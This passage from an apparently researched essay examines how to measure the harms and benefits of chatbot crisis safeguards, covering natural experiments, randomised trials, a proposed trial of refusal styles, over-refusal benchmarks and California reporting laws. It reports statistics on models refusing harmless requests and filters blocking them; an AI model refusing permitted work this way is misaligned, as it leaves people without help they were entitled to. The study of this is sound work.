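Several things could spoil the comparison:

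- **Users learn the rule.** Experienced users may word their messages to avoid the helpline script. Those just below 70 would then be more practised, and perhaps more attached to the chatbot, than those just above. An unusual pile-up of messages scoring 68 or 69 would be a warning sign.
- **The company uses each person's highest score.** Someone who keeps writing has more chances to cross the line, so people who stay just below it may simply have stopped sooner. It would be safer to use the first message that scores between 60 and 80, and to ignore later ones when forming the groups.
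- **Something else happens at 70.** If the same score also alerts a parent or switches the user to another model, the jump measures the whole package.
- **Users cross the line later.** A person who scores 69 today may score 75 tomorrow and get the script after all. The two groups would then have similar experiences, and the jump would understate the effect.
- **People disappear unevenly.** As with a survey, users whom the chatbot cuts off may be more likely to drop out of the follow-up.
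- **The real trend is curved.** A straight line can mistake a steep bend near 70 for a jump. Looking only at scores very close to 70 reduces this error but leaves fewer people to compare.

Sample size is a serious constraint. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 29,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.5% and 1.8%. Fitting a trend on each side of the cut-off would take several times as many. The largest companies might have enough users near the cut-off, but smaller ones would need to measure a more common outcome, such as whether people felt able to ask anyone for help in the following week.

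The result would apply to people who score about 70, not to someone who scores 95. But a small change in the cut-off affects only people who score near it. If the company found that ending conversations did net harm at 70, it would have a reason to try a cut-off of 75, or to respond more gently to scores in the low 70s.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Companies often release new features to some regions or accounts before others. When they release a safeguard this way, the users still waiting become a comparison group. Suppose region A gets a new crisis rule in March and region B gets it in June. Between February and April, serious self-harm falls from 40 to 34 cases per 100,000 users in A, and from 50 to 48 in B. Subtracting B's fall of two from A's fall of six gives an estimated effect of four fewer cases per 100,000. The two regions can start at different levels, but their self-harm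 rates must have been rising or falling at the same pace.

That assumption fails if the company bases the launch order on risk. It might start in a region that has just had a lawsuit or a cluster of crises, and a bad period often improves on its own. News coverage in the first region can also change how people in the second use the chatbot. Comparing the regions for several months before the first launch would reveal some of these problems.

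A less obvious mistake is to compare later regions with ones that already have the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard takes time to work, and in A it prevents four cases per 100,000 at first but eight by July. In B, which gets it in June, it prevents four by July. Cases also fell by four in A over the same weeks, so comparing B with A makes the safeguard seem to have had no effect in B. The company should compare each region only with those still waiting for the safeguard, and keep at least one region waiting long enough for slower effects to appear.

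A staggered release is easier to defend than withholding a safeguard indefinitely, since everyone gets it in the end. But a company can easily lose the chance to compare people who have the safeguard with people who don't yet, either by launching everywhere on the same day or by not measuring any outcomes until the release is complete. A regulator can also prevent the comparison by setting one date for everybody, as China did with its rules on human-like AI.

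The four designs estimate different parts of the net-harm sum. In that sum, r·e is the risk a safeguard removes for people it correctly flags, c is the risk it adds for them, and d is the risk it adds for people it flags by mistake.

| Design | What it estimates | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The whole sum, plus any effects of publicity or on people the safeguard never flags | Everyone the policy could reach |
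| Chance assignment to a decision-maker | r·e − c, mixed with d if some of the people were not at risk | Judgement calls |
| Regression discontinuity | The same mixture | People who score close to the cut-off |
| Staggered rollout | The whole sum, as far as it differs from what happened in places still waiting | Users in the regions or accounts that went first |

To isolate delivery harm, a company could introduce a gentler version of its script region by region. Or it could gently offer the helpline number to people who score between 50 and 70, and end the conversation only for those who score above 70. A jump in outcomes at 70 would then show the added effect of ending the conversation on people near that score.

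## Randomised experiments

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, whereas in a natural experiment they have to find cases where chance has already decided. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody recorded, such as whether a person has a friend to call. Small groups and uneven dropout can still make the results misleading, but randomised trials have shown that some help that seemed kind and sensible caused harm.

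### Help that left people worse off

Psychological debriefing became popular in the 1980s and 1990s as a way to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. Soon after an accident or disaster, a counsellor takes survivors through what happened and encourages them to express their feelings. In *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) tested it on 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. They used random numbers to assign each person to either a one-hour session, mostly within two days of the accident, or no session.

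Three years later, the researchers reached 61 of the patients. Those who had been debriefed had more general psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life. Six of the 30 debriefed patients reported major chronic health problems, compared with one of the 31 others. Among patients who had been very distressed at the start, only those who had not been debriefed had largely recovered from their trauma symptoms.

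That last comparison involves only 17 people, and those who were debriefed also had worse injuries. Adjusting for the injuries made the difference borderline. But trauma symptoms fell across the whole sample over the three years, so staff at a hospital that debriefed everyone would probably have seen many patients improve and credited debriefing.

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 15 trials of single debriefing sessions. Most of the trials were of poor quality. The review found no sign that debriefing prevented PTSD. In one trial, debriefed people had 2.5 times the odds of having PTSD a year later (plausible range 1.2 to 5.1). The evidence that debriefing doesn't work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm, but the reviewers thought both were good enough to say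 that compulsory debriefing should stop.

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, shows that people's own opinions can reveal little about such harm. Its organisers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited 253 boys for an average of five years, and many also got tutoring, medical care or trips to summer camp. Joan McCord traced the men 30 years later and published the results in 1978. About two-thirds of the men who had received help and answered her questions said the programme had been good for them.

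McCord found nothing in the records to support them. A man who felt grateful to his counsellor had no way of knowing how the other boy in his pair had turned out, but McCord could compare the two groups. About the same proportion of each had committed crimes, but among those who had, the helped men were more likely to have committed a second one. More of the helped men showed signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died tended to have died younger. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may explain some of these differences.

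McCord suggested, among other explanations, that the boys may have come to depend on outside help and suffered when it stopped. If so, part of the harm came from ending the programme, not from the programme itself. The study couldn't test this because the help ended for every boy who received it.

*Annual Research Review*, an article on mental health in schools, distinguishes two kinds of harm that programmes can cause. A paradoxical effect worsens the outcome the programme was meant to improve, as when prison visits meant to scare young offenders increased reoffending. An externality harms a different outcome or different people. A crisis script would have a paradoxical effect if it led to more self-harm, and an externality if it made users afraid to mention suicidal thoughts to their doctor. A trial that recorded only self-harm over the next month might miss the externality.

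WISE Teens, a well-known recent example of a harmful programme, is weaker evidence because its researchers didn't randomise. The programme consists of eight school lessons on handling emotions, adapted from dialectical behaviour therapy. Harvey and colleagues tested it on 1,071 students at four Australian schools and published the results in 2023. According to The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools*, students who took the lessons ended up 0.28 standard deviations more anxious and 0.22 standard deviations more depressed than the others. They also reported worse relationships with their parents, both straight afterwards and six months later.

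The researchers had planned a randomised trial but couldn't fit one around the schools' timetables. Instead, according to the trial's registry entry (ANZCTR, *Building Resilience in Adolescence*, 2016), each school volunteered either its Year 8 or its Year 9, so one group was older than the other. Harvey and colleagues adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for everything else that may differ between year groups in a handful of schools. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse, a US government body that grades such research, gives the study its lowest rating (*WISE Teens*).

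Researchers disagree about how common such harm is. *Debate*, an article critical of mental health programmes for whole school classes, cites a review in which a third of the high-quality studies reported at least one negative outcome. About half of these outcomes appeared only in subgroups, such as younger pupils. A study that checks many outcomes in many subgroups will often find a bad result by chance, so probably fewer than a third of the programmes did harm. *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, a reply to a related article, warns that exaggerating the harm may lead schools to drop programmes that work. Chatbot companies could drop effective safeguards for the same reason.

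### Deciding by chance who stops

These trials gave people something new. To measure the harm of taking something away, researchers can start with people who already have it and randomly choose who keeps it. Drug researchers call this a randomised withdrawal trial.

The ANTLER trial (Lewis et al., 2021) enrolled 478 patients of British general practices who had been taking antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half kept taking their drug. The other half took identical-looking pills that tapered them off the drug over a month or two. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group. Within a year, depression had returned in 56% of those who stopped and 39% of those who continued.

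Of every 100 patients who stopped, 56 relapsed within the year. Judging by the second group, about 39 of them would have relapsed anyway, so stopping caused about 17 relapses, or one for every six people who stopped. Without that comparison, a critic could have blamed stopping for all 56. A supporter of stopping could point out that the other 44 stayed well. Without the trial, both the harm and the number of people who could safely stop would have been guesswork.

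ANTLER also shows the limits of the design. Some withdrawal symptoms resemble depression, so a few of the early relapses may have been withdrawal. The result applies only to people who felt well and were willing to stop. Lewis and colleagues tapered everyone who stopped, so they can't say how much worse an abrupt stop would have been. A trial with companion chatbots could test this by assigning users to keep the companion, lose it gradually or lose it at once, but users would know which group they were in.

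### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The closest equivalent for chatbots so far is an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because the one-day group also abstained briefly, the two groups' experiences differed less than they would have if that group had given up nothing.

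Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That group also reported more support from other people (0.10) and more in-person contact (0.18). Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. The researchers found no clear effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

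Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It's unclear why. Its members said they were using AI less than the others were, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared show no clear difference. The follow-up covered only 442 of the original 625 people.

The effects are small, and if giving up AI did nothing, chance would produce a fall in loneliness of this size about 3% of the time. People earned an $80 bonus for abstaining for two weeks and $5.71 for abstaining for a day, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates.

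Even so, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that people are generally worse off without a chatbot. If losing one hurt most regular users, their mood would probably have dropped within two weeks, and it didn't. Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, even though they might seem to have more to lose.

It is much weaker evidence about people who lose an AI companion. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. They had volunteered, were being paid, and knew when they would get their access back. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a spouse would probably refuse, so the recruitment rules screened out the people most likely to be hurt.

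Some people could also have ended up worse off without this showing in the average. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 8.8% of the answers described worse or mixed results. These people may have had a bad two weeks for unrelated reasons, and the share would probably be different if a company removed a companion.

An experiment that gives people a companion chatbot can't measure the harm of taking one away. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no overall effect on people's social health or relationships. That suggests a few weeks with a companion does little to a typical new user, but someone who has confided in one for two years may still suffer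 if it disappears. To measure that harm, researchers need to randomly assign people who already have a companion to keep or lose access to it, and pay both groups equally.

### The trial that nobody has run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned distressed users to different kinds of refusal and then tracked what happened to them. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a search for studies up to the end of 2025, found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited what chatbots wrote. It calls for research on how these replies affect people in the short and long term.

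The nearest trial predates today's chatbots. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko, an app on which people support one another. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It also asked a random half how likely they were to use the list. Those who said they were unlikely to use it could choose a reason and read a short response. For example, the app told people who feared a visit from the police that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

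Several hours later, 48.9% of those in the group with the extra help said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. Only 41.3% of the users answered this follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Either way, the rates are far above the zero that Ajmani and colleagues found for helplines. But Koko's list included text and online services, and nobody checked the answers. One of the researchers co-founded Koko.

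A Dutch suicide prevention helpline then tried a similar idea and got a different result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomised 1,222 people who had taken an online test, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. Half got a message that addressed their own reason for not making contact, and half got general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the first group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people in the first group were slightly more satisfied and said they were more likely to get in touch later.

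In the Dutch trial, people liked the tailored message more but did not act on it. On Koko, the two groups rated the app about equally, although one used more services. A company that chose its crisis script by user ratings could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either trial.

Recent experiments on refusals rely on participants' ratings. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares how users perceive five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full compliance. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged answers to factual questions. Explaining a refusal made it more satisfying when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. People in distress may likewise prefer a reply that is bad for them.

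### A design for it

A trial of refusal styles would need adults who had agreed to take part while calm, before any crisis. It would randomly assign each person to one style when they agreed, and they would always get that style. The assignment would take effect only when the crisis rule first fired, which would happen under the same conditions for everyone.

In the abrupt group, the chatbot would give a scripted sentence and a crisis number, then end the conversation. In the staged group, it would acknowledge what the person had said and explain the limit before giving the same number. It would then ask what might stop the person from using the number, as Koko did. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the replies that urged people to seek help. The chatbot could also help the person practise the call, as Kaveladze and colleagues suggest. The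 staged handover is close to Ni and Yang's proposed Compassionate Completion Standard, but it would end after a fixed number of replies, say eight, to limit the risk of prolonging a dangerous conversation.

People at high risk may want something different from people at low risk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), users of AI chatbots ranked six possible replies to a message about suicide. The reply that ranked highest on average acknowledged the person and then showed crisis resources. Users disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred resources or a handover to a human over continuing the conversation, but those with two or more markers of risk had almost no preference. A trial should therefore balance its groups by risk and report results separately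 for people at higher risk.

If someone wrote that they were about to act, the trial would stop applying to them and a trained person would take over, whichever group they were in. The results would then say nothing about how to treat people in that position. For everyone else, researchers would ask questions at three points:

- **After one hour:** how distressed and how rejected the person feels, and whether they have contacted anyone. Silence would be hard to interpret, since 16% of the people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues simply went to sleep after talking to the chatbot.
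- **After one day:** whether they have talked to a friend, a professional or a crisis service, and whether they have moved to another chatbot.
- **After four weeks:** how strong their suicidal thoughts are, whether they have needed hospital care for self-harm, and whether they would ask for help again.

The researchers would have to name one main outcome in advance. Suicidal thoughts after four weeks would be a reasonable choice, because a measurement after one hour can't distinguish a bad evening from a lasting setback. The last question matters too, because Ni and Yang's theory predicts that an abrupt refusal makes people avoid asking for help.

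For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

**People per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a score on a scale, the size of each group is 2 × 7.85 divided by the square of the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations. The rates in the table are invented. Those for hospital care come from the earlier example in which a gentler version of the safeguard halved the added risk.

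| Outcome | Abrupt | Staged | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within four weeks | 0.010% | 0.008% | 3.5 million |
| Hospital care for self-harm | 1.9% | 1.65% | 44,000 |
| Contact with a person or service within a day | 40% | 45% | 1,530 |
| Score for suicidal thoughts after four weeks | – | 0.1 standard deviations lower | 1,570 |

Even the figure of 44,000 assumes that everyone in the trial is at risk. If half of them were false alarms with almost no risk, each group would need about 88,000 people. Only the largest companies could attempt that, and no trial is likely to be big enough to compare deaths. Researchers therefore need proxies, which are more common outcomes that they expect to rise and fall with deaths.

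Proxies such as calls to crisis services can mislead. More calls would normally be a good sign, but people might also call more because the refusal had made them feel worse. Some calls also lead to involuntary hospital care, which seems to have harmed some people in the Allegheny County study. Requiring both a rise in contact and a fall in suicidal thoughts would be safer than relying on either alone.

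A trial that relied on proxies would also be too small to show that the staged version was safe. With 1,570 people in each group and the rates in the table, we would expect about 30 people in the abrupt group and 26 in the staged group to need hospital care. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by seven or eight, so the staged group could easily have the higher count even if the staged version were safer. Researchers should still publish the counts, because they could then pool results from ten trials that used the same definitions.

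Recruitment would be slow. If OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% applied to volunteers, about 15 out of 10,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Finding the 3,140 people the trial needs would take four years, even if nobody appeared twice and everyone answered the questions. With 200,000 volunteers, it would take at least ten weeks. Researchers could instead recruit people who already have symptoms, as *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* did in the second phase of its study of a wellness chatbot.

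Earlier trials also suggest contacting both groups outside the app and paying them the same amount for answering. High-risk users on Koko were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up. In a trial of refusals, the number of people who disappeared from each group would itself be a result.

An independent board would need to see serious events as they happened and have the power to stop the trial. Suppose it reviewed the trial after the first 30 hospital admissions for self-harm. If the two versions were equally safe and the groups were the same size, 22 or more of the 30 admissions would be in the staged group less than 1% of the time, so the board could stop the trial if that happened. Stopping at 20 would protect people sooner, but the board would then stop about one trial in 20 even if the versions were equally safe. The board should apply the same rule to the abrupt group and be free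 to act on a single alarming case, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice during a staged handover.

### Whether it is fair to randomise protection

Many people will feel that chance should never decide what help a suicidal person gets. The usual answer in medicine is that a trial can be fair if experts don't know which treatment is better and nobody gets less than accepted care. This rules out giving one group no crisis information, or assigning people to a version that researchers already have good reason to think is worse just to document the damage.

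The uncertainty about refusal styles seems real. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that no agreed standard exists even for how these chatbots should identify a crisis. Clinicians disagree about referrals, and companies' chatbots handle the same message differently, so the response a distressed person gets already depends on which app they use.

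Developers who feel sure that a gentle handover is better still have reason to test it. Debriefing was gentle too, and its supporters would have found it cruel to withhold it from half of the people in a hospital ward, but in the Oxford trial the people who went without it did better.

Supporters of trials also argue that introducing an untested safeguard is already an uncontrolled experiment. When a company changes its crisis script for everybody at once, it exposes millions of people to unknown effects and has no comparison group for measuring them. A trial would expose fewer people and let the company find out which script to keep.

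The argument is strong, but it can be taken too far. A company that changes a script in good faith is trying to help the people who get it, while a trial partly uses its participants to help others. Companies could also use "it's all an experiment anyway" as an excuse to secretly test what keeps distressed users talking. The lack of records is a reason to start keeping them, but trials still need consent, outside review and a promise to publish the results whatever they are.

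Earlier researchers handled consent in different ways. Koko's users had accepted general terms that allowed research, and the app routinely assigned people to different versions. A Harvard review board approved the analysis of the existing anonymous data. Van der Burgt and colleagues asked each visitor to consent first, and those who declined got the ordinary self-test. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users of a health app should know about such experiments, and whether the experiments should need a greater likely benefit when many users are vulnerable.

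Asking someone for consent in the middle of a crisis would itself interrupt them, and they may not be able to weigh the request. Asking months earlier avoids these problems but leaves out people who ignore such requests, who may include some of the most isolated. A company could use its logs to check how much volunteers differ from other users, but it would still have to be cautious about applying the results to everyone.

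Teenagers are the hardest group to include, although many safeguards are aimed at them. They would usually need a parent's permission, and for some the parent is part of the problem. But a company that has already decided to end a service for them could randomise how gradually it does so without denying anyone protection altogether. Character.AI could have phased out access over eight weeks instead of four for a random half of its teenage users, and checked on both groups in the spring.

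## Why these harms go unmeasured

Technology companies routinely test changes on a random share of their users, so they know how to run a trial of crisis scripts. Nobody seems to have published one, and the reasons have more to do with how developers test for safety and what courts and regulators look at than with any technical obstacle. Some of these causes would be easy to fix.

### Benchmarks that count refusals

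Developers do measure one kind of mistake, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* and is refused because of the word "kill". Two benchmarks from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain many such requests, and researchers report the share that a model refuses.

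The older tests of whether models refuse harmless requests have become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and trickier set. Spoken requests can be even harder. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of harmless requests that seemed harmful.

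None of these figures cover what happens after a refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) uses a language model to judge only whether a reply was "an unwarranted denial". The test has no users, so it can't measure whether people feel rejected or simply rephrase the question and move on.

The scoring can also hide differences in how a model refuses. OR-Bench's method sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest something else without answering. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses these classes but counts both kinds of refusal the same. The staged exit that Ni and Yang propose could therefore score no better than a hard stop under that method.

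*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a finer scale, from 1 for a full answer to 5 for a reply that scolds the user, refuses even safe related requests or ends the conversation. A developer could use it to find a chatbot's harshest replies. But a language model assigns the grade from the text alone, and the scale doesn't show whether a 5 hurts people more than a 3. One woman in the Tang interviews had come to prefer hard refusals to soft ones.

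An over-refusal benchmark gives only a rough estimate of f, the false-alarm rate in the sum for net harm, because researchers choose tricky prompts and real users mostly write easier ones. The benchmark doesn't estimate d, the harm that each false alarm does. Because it contains only harmless requests, it also leaves out delivery harm, which falls on people the safeguard was right to act on.

Tools that look for dangerous content don't detect refusals of harmless questions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, would correctly label such a refusal "safe". If a company monitored its chatbot only with a tool like this, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score.

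Some of the most abrupt refusals come from a company's filters rather than from the model. One filter can stop a request before the model has finished answering, and another can block the finished reply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that on OR-Bench's hardest prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A test that looked only at what the model wrote would have missed the filter's refusals, which were nearly three-quarters of the total.

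Benchmarks for child safety often treat refusal as a success. Cha and colleagues describe several that do, including MinorBench. They give the example of asking what happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party, which MinorBench might class as inappropriate in a classroom. A 15-year-old might ask this because a friend has just passed out. Many of the practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed would probably consider a refusal in that case a failure, but the benchmark would count it as a success.

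Benchmark designers could fix part of this with little extra work by grading how a model refuses, both when it is right to refuse and when the request is harmless. They would have to involve people to learn about the consequences of refusals.

### Longer tests that still stop at the text

Two studies from 2026 are much closer to real conversations. In the October study of declined referrals, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots. Clinicians developed 15 opening messages at three levels of severity, and the researchers used each message to start ten conversations with each chatbot. The scripted user turned down every referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

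The chatbots gave a referral in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so they would all have scored nearly the same on a test of single replies. They diverged after the user said no. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral immediately in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still included a referral after the user had said no ten times.

This is sensible to test because real people often decline referrals. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide don't call. They also note that programmes to encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. A chatbot's referral could therefore seem more persuasive without leading to more calls.

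But the scripted user couldn't call anyone, so Nepal and colleagues leave open how a chatbot should respond. They write that answering that question requires experimental evidence about help-seeking.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. The researchers ran 14 scripted ten-turn conversations five times on each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

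| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the newer models were better at noticing a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding risky advice. Some gaps were larger in individual scenarios than on average. In a scenario about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection while the user was first disclosing the self-harm, and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

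Keeman and Keeman's scores don't establish their conclusion that what users experienced as lost empathy was really a change in how the models handled risk. Nearly all the scores are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference in empathy to show. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, so it may not be the model that most disappointed users were complaining about. Above all, the scripted user had no history with any of the models, so the scores can't capture the loss to someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year.

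The study is more useful for assessing the harms that the intervention prevented. If GPT-4o missed signs of self-harm that a newer model catches, replacing it may have prevented some harm. But this finding is also about text, and estimating the number of injuries prevented would require data on users.

Researchers also have a practical reason to count referrals, which is that annotators can agree on them. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with distressed users, with delusional beliefs in half of the conditions. One of its measures was whether each reply directed the user to professional or social support, so a bare hotline number would earn full marks. Trained annotators' agreement on this measure was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whether a reply dismissed the user's emotions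 was only 0.27. Dismissal is much closer to delivery harm, and asking the user would probably be an easier way to measure it.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that text analysis can't replace information about the person. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The researchers want studies to record whether people engaged with support after a conversation, how they slept and what they did next. They compare a hard refusal to a psychotherapist walking out, though they accept that the evidence from therapy and crisis lines doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

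Studying text is faster and cheaper than studying people, which explains much of researchers' preference for it. Nepal and colleagues needed no approval from an ethics board for their 2,550 conversations, because no people took part. A study that followed 100 distressed users for a month would need approval, staff who could respond to emergencies, and much more time. The company might have replaced the model by the time the study ended. Companies could afford such studies, but few academic teams could keep up with every new version.

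### People who drop out of the data

Users who would ignore a follow-up survey, whether the safeguard hurt or helped them, may also stop using the product, so the company can't easily use its own logs to find out what happened to them.

In a hypothetical example, a crisis script cuts off 1,000 people, and 250 of them are still upset a week later. Of the upset people, 150 leave the app for good, as do 150 of the other 750. If the company then surveys the 700 who still use the app, it will find that 100 of them, or 14%, are upset. The figure is 25% for all 1,000 people and 50% for those who left.

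Forums tend to overstate these harms because they attract complaints. A company may reasonably dismiss an angry forum as unrepresentative, but a survey of its remaining users isn't representative either. To avoid both biases, the company would have to sample from everyone the script acted on and have a way to reach those who left.

Teenagers are harder to reach. Cha and colleagues cite research showing that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part in studies that require parental consent. Children may also hold back sensitive information if researchers can't promise them confidentiality. After an age ban, a survey that required a parent's permission would probably reach mostly teenagers who got on well with their parents, who may have had the least to lose from the ban. Ethics boards can sometimes waive the consent requirement, but that only partly fixes the problem.

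### Visible and invisible mistakes

Drug regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one, and the harm from delay is harder to see. If an approved drug injures people, doctors can often identify the patients, journalists can interview them and politicians can hold hearings. If a regulator delays a drug that would have saved people, those who die appear to have died of their disease. Delay can kill as many people as a bad approval, but its victims don't know that it harmed them. Critics have long argued that this makes regulators too cautious.

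Chatbot companies are in a similar position. When someone dies by suicide after a chatbot has written something harmful, the death usually has several causes, but the family can find the messages, and a court can read them and see which company's chatbot wrote them. If the chatbot had instead given a hotline number and ended the conversation, the record would seem to show that the company did what it was supposed to do.

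In the invented example from the arithmetic of net harm, the safeguard correctly flagged 1,350 people. About 26 of them came to serious harm, and the safeguard caused about seven of those harms. An investigator who read all 26 transcripts would find that the chatbot followed its protocol every time, and could not tell which seven harms the safeguard had caused. Only a comparison with people who got no safeguard, or a different one, could show that it had caused any.

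California's laws give this imbalance legal force. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who felt humiliated by a referral that complied with the law would have no claim under it. They could try to sue under other laws, but would have to show that they would have been better off without the referral.

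A newer California law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies could be liable for failing to act. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that a child who suffers "an actual harm" from a violation can sue. But Cha and colleagues point out that a guardian who receives such alerts may be the person harming the child. In that case, the alert required by law could itself cause harm.

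Companies also earn money when people keep talking, which discourages refusals, and the newer models in the Nepal study dropped referrals sooner, so chatbots may not refuse too much overall. The effect of legal risk on measurement is easier to predict. A company can avoid creating records that a plaintiff's lawyer may later request by never asking people how a refusal affected them.

Drug regulation suggests a partial solution. Once a trial has shown that a drug saves lives, anyone can estimate how many deaths a year's delay in approving it would cause, even though nobody can name the people who would die. A good trial of crisis scripts would make it possible to estimate the harms of an abrupt refusal in the same way. Engineers can't remove the legal risk of running such a trial, though, so legislators or courts would have to address it.

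### Reporting rules that count referrals

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing certain replies about suicide. The report cannot cover whether anyone used a referral or how people fared afterwards, because under the law it "shall include only the information listed".

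Oregon and Washington have followed with similar requirements that take effect in January 2027 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, Oregon also asks companies how clinical practice guides the chatbot when someone remains suicidal after a referral. Nepal and colleagues tested that situation, but a company can answer just by describing its policy.

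A California bill, AB 1988, would make the hard stop a legal requirement. If a user sent a second message within 72 hours showing intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill had reached the state Senate by May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). It partly addresses delivery harm. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the chatbot would have to acknowledge the person's distress and could not describe the pause as a punishment.

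| Law or bill | What companies must report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals; protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Number of crisis referrals; protocols; approach to users who remain suicidal | The public, on a website |
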